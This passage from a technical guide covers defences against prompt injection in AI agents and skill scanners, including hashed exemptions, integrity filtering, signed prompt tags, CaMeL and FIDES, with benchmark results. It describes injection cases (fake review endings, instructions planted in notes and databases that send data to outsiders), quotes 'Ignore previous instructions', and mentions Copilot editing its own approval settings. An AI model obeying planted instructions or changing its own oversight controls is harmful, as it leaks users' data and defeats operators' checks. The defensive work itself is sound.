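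The rules must not contain a forgeable exemption of their own, because a finding that a rule never reports can't trigger the floor. Adversa AI found this mistake in another scanner, skill-security-scan, which skips a network warning for addresses on trusted sites. The scanner treats a site as trusted if a trusted name appears anywhere in the address, so an attacker can avoid the warning by using their own site with that name in its address. The scanner should instead extract the address's actual domain and compare it with the list of trusted sites. Even then, Adversa AI warns against treating popular developer sites as safe destinations, because strangers can create pages and storage on many of them.

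## Keeping exemptions outside the text

In most of the failures so far, the person who wrote the text also supplied the reason for exempting it. Seven designs remove some or all of the writer's control over whether the text is exempt. Each leaves a gap, so an operator usually has to combine several.

| Design | What it stops | Main cost | Where it still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore markers in untrusted text | Forged comments, headers and tags | Honest authors' markers stop working too | Ordinary sentences that persuade a language model |
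| Let text raise suspicion but never lower it | Authors who call their own work safe | Outsiders can cause false alarms | Harmful text with no warning sign |
| Keep exemptions in a policy only the operator can write | Exemptions that strangers add | Someone has to maintain the policy | Approved content that later changes |
| Tie each exemption to a hash of the content | Changes after approval | A new review after every edit | Content that was already harmful at approval |
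| Add an owner, a reason and an expiry date | Forgotten exemptions | Regular renewals | Renewals without a real check |
| Sign markers cryptographically | Forged or altered markers | Managing keys | Harmful content with a valid signature |
| Label data by origin and enforce the labels outside the model | Injected instructions that would trigger forbidden actions | Fewer completed tasks, and setup work for every tool | Missing or wrong labels and policies |

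### Markers that can only raise suspicion

Ignoring markers is the easiest change when a tool already has an option for it, such as PromptShield's setting that turns off its directives. This works fully against markers with a fixed form, but it can't stop a reassuring sentence from influencing a language model.

A less drastic rule is to keep reading the markers but let them count in one direction:

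final suspicion = the higher of the detector's rating and the text's own

A skill's claims about its own safety can then increase the scrutiny it gets but not reduce it. As with the severity floor, an ordinary program has to apply the rule. Strangers can still trigger an alarm by adding a phrase to someone else's web page. Nothing on the page can cancel that alarm, so the operator needs a way to clear it from outside.

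*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) applies the same principle to the instructions that an agent writes for itself. A user might ask for an analysis of quarterly sales, and the agent might turn this into a narrower instruction to search one report for revenue figures. Each new instruction inherits the limits of the one it came from and can only add to them:

permissions(new instruction) ⊆ permissions(original instruction)

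Text hidden in the report therefore can't give the agent a power that the user's request didn't include. It can still lead the agent to misuse a power the request did include, so a request that grants broad permissions gets little protection.

### A policy that strangers can't write

GitHub's agentic workflows are AI agents that run automatically on a code repository, for example to sort new issues, which are bug reports or requests. On a public project, strangers can write issues. GitHub protects these agents with integrity filtering, which decides what an agent may read based on who wrote it and what the maintainers did with it. A gateway between the agent and GitHub removes anything below the operator's minimum integrity level before the model sees it.

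The highest level is for changes that maintainers have merged into the project. Below it are items from owners, members and collaborators ("approved"), then items from other contributors ("unapproved"), then everything else ("none"). GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* presents this as a formal version of a maintainer's intuition about whom to trust. The operator can make exceptions, and the gateway applies the first rule that matches:

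1. If the operator has blocked the author, remove the item.
2. If the item has a refusal label, lower it to "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, raise the item to at least "approved".
4. If the item has an approval label, raise it to at least "approved".

A refusal overrides an approval, and no rule depends on the wording of the item. A security team can keep the lists in central settings that apply across an organisation's workflows. The gateway logs each item it removes, with the author and the reason, so an operator can check whether the filter is discarding useful reports.

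An approval label is attached to an issue, though, and the rule checks for the label without checking whether the text has changed since the maintainer read it. Operators should find out whether an author can edit an issue after approval. An optional feature lets a trusted person approve an item with a thumbs-up or a heart. People commonly use those to express agreement, so a maintainer who only meant "I have this bug too" could accidentally approve the text for the agent.

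The filter has other gaps. Private repositories have no minimum level by default, while public ones start at "approved". Steps that run before the agent use the minimum level but ignore the lists of users and labels. The strict setting is also unsuitable for some uses, since an agent that sorts bug reports from newcomers has to read them. GitHub suggests a lower level for such cases and warns operators of agents that read everything not to apply the results without review.

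### One skill under four kinds of exemption

Suppose a skill, like the one on ClawHub, quotes "Ignore previous instructions" as an example of an attack. A detector reports the phrase, and a reviewer confirms that the skill is harmless. Months later, the author changes the skill so that the phrase becomes an instruction to the agent. The detector would report the same phrase under the same rule, and whether that report is suppressed depends on the exemption.

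If the exemption is a comment in the skill, the author leaves it in place and the scanner drops the finding, whether or not there was a review.

If the operator's policy exempts a file by its path, a stranger can't add an entry to that policy. But a new version of the file has the same path, so it is also exempt.

If the policy contains a hash of the approved file, a new version of the file won't match it. The exemption then lapses, the finding returns, and a reviewer can compare the two versions.

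With no exemption, the detector reports the new version too, but it has also reported the old version at every scan. A reviewer who has dismissed that alarm many times may well dismiss it again.

Now suppose the operator has 20 such files, each updated monthly, and scans them daily. Someone reviews every file once at the start.

| Exemption | What happens to the changed skill | Reviews in the first year |
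|---|---|---|
| Comment in the skill | It passes | 20 |
| Path in the operator's policy | It passes | 20 |
| Hash in the operator's policy | The finding returns because the file changed | 260 |
| None | The usual finding appears again | 7,300 |

The hash adds 20 × 12 = 240 reviews to the original 20. At six minutes each, they take 24 hours a year. The 7,300 figure is 20 files times 365 scans. An operator who scans each version only once would have 260 findings to review even without an exemption, so a hash saves work only when the detector scans the same version repeatedly.

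### Making the reviews affordable

The operator can cut the 240 reviews to 80, or eight hours of work, by keeping the approved versions in use and reviewing updates once a quarter. However, a useful fix may arrive three months late.

Another way is to hash only the passage that contains the quotation. The detector still checks the rest of the file, and if one update in ten changes the passage, 24 reviews a year remain. But the meaning of a quotation depends on the text around it, so an author could leave the passage alone and change what the skill tells the agent to do with it. This would not be safe for a skill from an unknown author, where it is better to hash the whole file and any other files the skill loads.

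Old entries cause less trouble in a list of hashes than in a list of paths. A forgotten path exempts whatever anyone later puts there, while a forgotten hash exempts only the exact content that someone once approved. That content can still do harm if it turns out to be malicious and someone reinstalls it. An expiry date limits this risk, and it matters most for files that never change, since updating a file voids its exemption anyway. Each entry should also include an owner's name, so that colleagues know whom to ask, and the reason for the exemption, so that they know what to check. The operator should keep the date, name and reason in its own records rather than in the exempted file.

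No record can make reviewers read carefully. If one update in 240 is malicious, the reviewer sees 239 harmless ones, and someone who approves every update without reading it has in effect exempted the path. Showing only what changed since the approved version helps, because the reviewer has less to read and is less likely to miss the important line.

A policy is also useless if the agent can edit it, as GitHub Copilot could edit its own approval settings. The operator should keep the policy where the agent's account can't write, and load it before the agent reads anything untrusted. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes an eight-character hash of a workflow's policy settings, which helps the software detect changes to them. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion values, which is enough to detect an operator's edits. An exemption needs a full-length hash such as SHA-256,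 because an attacker could try variations of a malicious file until one matched the shorter hash.

### Signed markers

A signature can make a marker safe to carry inside the text. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, proposes this for the segments of a prompt. The operator's software wraps each segment in a tag that gives its type, its trust rating and optionally its source and time. It then computes a signature with a secret key:

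signature = Sign(secret key, hash(content + tag details))

Before the prompt reaches the model, a gateway uses the matching public key to check every signature. If anyone has altered a segment or its rating, the check fails and the gateway rejects the whole prompt. The model only has to treat the segments according to their ratings. Because current models aren't trained to do this, Peh adds instructions that explain the tags and forbid obeying anything in an untrusted segment.

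Peh tested the method in October 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated restaurant reviews from 1 to 5, and half of the reviews contained a false ending followed by a note asking for a rating of 100. The attacks succeeded 260 times out of 300 (86.7%) without the tags and instructions, and 0 times out of 300 with them. Signing and checking took a negligible 2.24 milliseconds per request.

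The experiment doesn't show that the signatures caused the improvement. The protected prompts had both the signed tags and the instructions, and Peh didn't test the same instructions with unsigned tags. Since the models can't verify a signature, unsigned tags might have worked equally well against these attacks, which didn't imitate the tags. Peh tested an imitation only once, and the gateway rejected it. The signature lets the gateway reject imitations reliably, but whether the model follows a genuine tag still depends on the model, as Peh acknowledges.

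If the system rejects the whole prompt, a reviewer who pastes in a false tag could keep the rest of it from being processed. A harmless article that quotes a tag as an example would presumably trigger the same rejection. Peh treats attacks that aim only to disrupt the service as out of scope.

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) relies less on the model. It separates signed instructions from all other text, and a gate outside the model allows an action only if the signed instructions authorise it. Its security proof assumes that attackers can't forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. Under those assumptions, text that an attacker adds outside the signed part has practically no chance of authorising a forbidden action, even if it leads the model to attempt one.

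The signer's identity matters as much as the signing method. In the skill example, the author's signature would not help because, like a DKIM signature, it proves where the file came from, not that it is safe. A reviewer's signature on the approved version would work like an entry in the operator's list of hashes, but it could also travel with the file. Because copies may exist anywhere, the signature is harder to withdraw, so the signed details should include an expiry date.

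### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, which divides the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside content. It writes a short Python program that carries out the request.
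2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's output in a variable. The privileged model doesn't see the contents.
3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where every value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against the operator's policy for that tool.

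Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be emailed to a colleague, and the notes contain an instruction to send them to a stranger as well. The program already exists before any model reads the notes, and it sends only one email, to the colleague. The instruction might spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email.

If the recipient's address also comes from the notes, an attacker could change it without changing the fixed program, so the policy check has to catch that. According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL allows detailed rules by recording who may receive each value, but the protection then depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

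### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In their demonstration, one agent read job applicants' details from a database. A coordinating agent had the details summarised and asked a third agent to email the summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction to also email the details to an outsider. The first two agents handled this instruction safely as data, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted user request and sent the extra email.

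The untrusted text had gained an exemption by passing through a trusted sender, much as outside messages did in OpenClaw's wake hooks. The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data, and the receiving agent's planner can't see the data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

To measure the effect, the researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and arrangement. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

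| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test. CaMeL's advantage is that its main protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

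The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. This is partly because the planner has to write its program before any results are available, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns.

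These tests used no policies on the data passed to tools. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes in AgentDojo. They also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secret data. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

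Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that covers the tracking, including for agents that write and run their own code. Any decision to treat untrusted data as trusted must be an explicit command in the program, where a reviewer can find it. With its checks always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

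### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the planner adjust its plan as results arrive. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the software works out the new labels:

trusted(result) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

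readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's inbox contains an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and one from Marco asking about them. Priya's email is labeled with the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's with {Alex, Marco}. Only Alex is in both sets, so the agent must ask before sending Marco a reply based on both emails. The example involves no attack, which shows that the labels can also prevent ordinary mistakes.

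When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels. An action with serious consequences must result from a trusted decision, and a message can go only to people who are allowed to read its contents. Some policies accept either condition, so a user can deliberately share private data.

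To send a summary of three emails, for example, the planner fetches them into a variable, has the quarantined model write a summary into a second variable, and passes that second variable to the messaging tool. The planner never reads the emails, so they can't affect whether it sends the summary. A malicious email could still make the summary misleading.

Some tasks depend on the content of untrusted data, such as creating a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, and the operator may allow the planner to act on it. This is a narrow exemption for untrusted data, because an attacker can influence only one bit.

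Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. FIDES without its policy checks fell for 21, and with them for none. The ordinary agent also fell for none once it had the checks, so they are what guarantees the blocking. The variables mainly help the agent remain useful, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
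|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The loss compared with an unprotected agent is large, though its size depends on the model. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Costa and colleagues' zero does not count attacks that only altered the wording of an output, or actions that the policy allowed. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That is a reasonable way to test the checks, but a real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

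### Missing labels and too many approvals

Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the software treats data from a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. This default repeats the evil bit's mistake of treating unmarked data as safe. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. It should, at least for any agent that can send messages or change files.

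Labelling takes work. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from input to output, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests that MCP annotations could reduce this work, for instance by always allowing tools that the server marks as read-only and closed to outside systems, but this is safe only if the operator trusts the server.

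When a call breaks the policy, these systems can ask a person to decide. Microsoft warns that human approval "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance", so fewer requests are better. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the requests on AgentDojo. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Label checks reduced this to 32 and FIDES to 19, with similar completion rates, so enforcing the policy can save users work as well as block attacks.

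Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning. With o4-mini, it needed 19 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 75.7%. The experiment assumed that people would approve harmless actions and stop malicious ones, so it measured how often an agent asked for approval but not how well people would judge the requests.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Like an exemption by hash, the endorsement covers only the data the agent holds at that moment, not anything the sender writes later. But if the user overlooks an eleventh job hidden in the email, the agent can also do that job without asking. Endorsement is therefore sensible for a short message that the user can read in full, but not for a long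 document.
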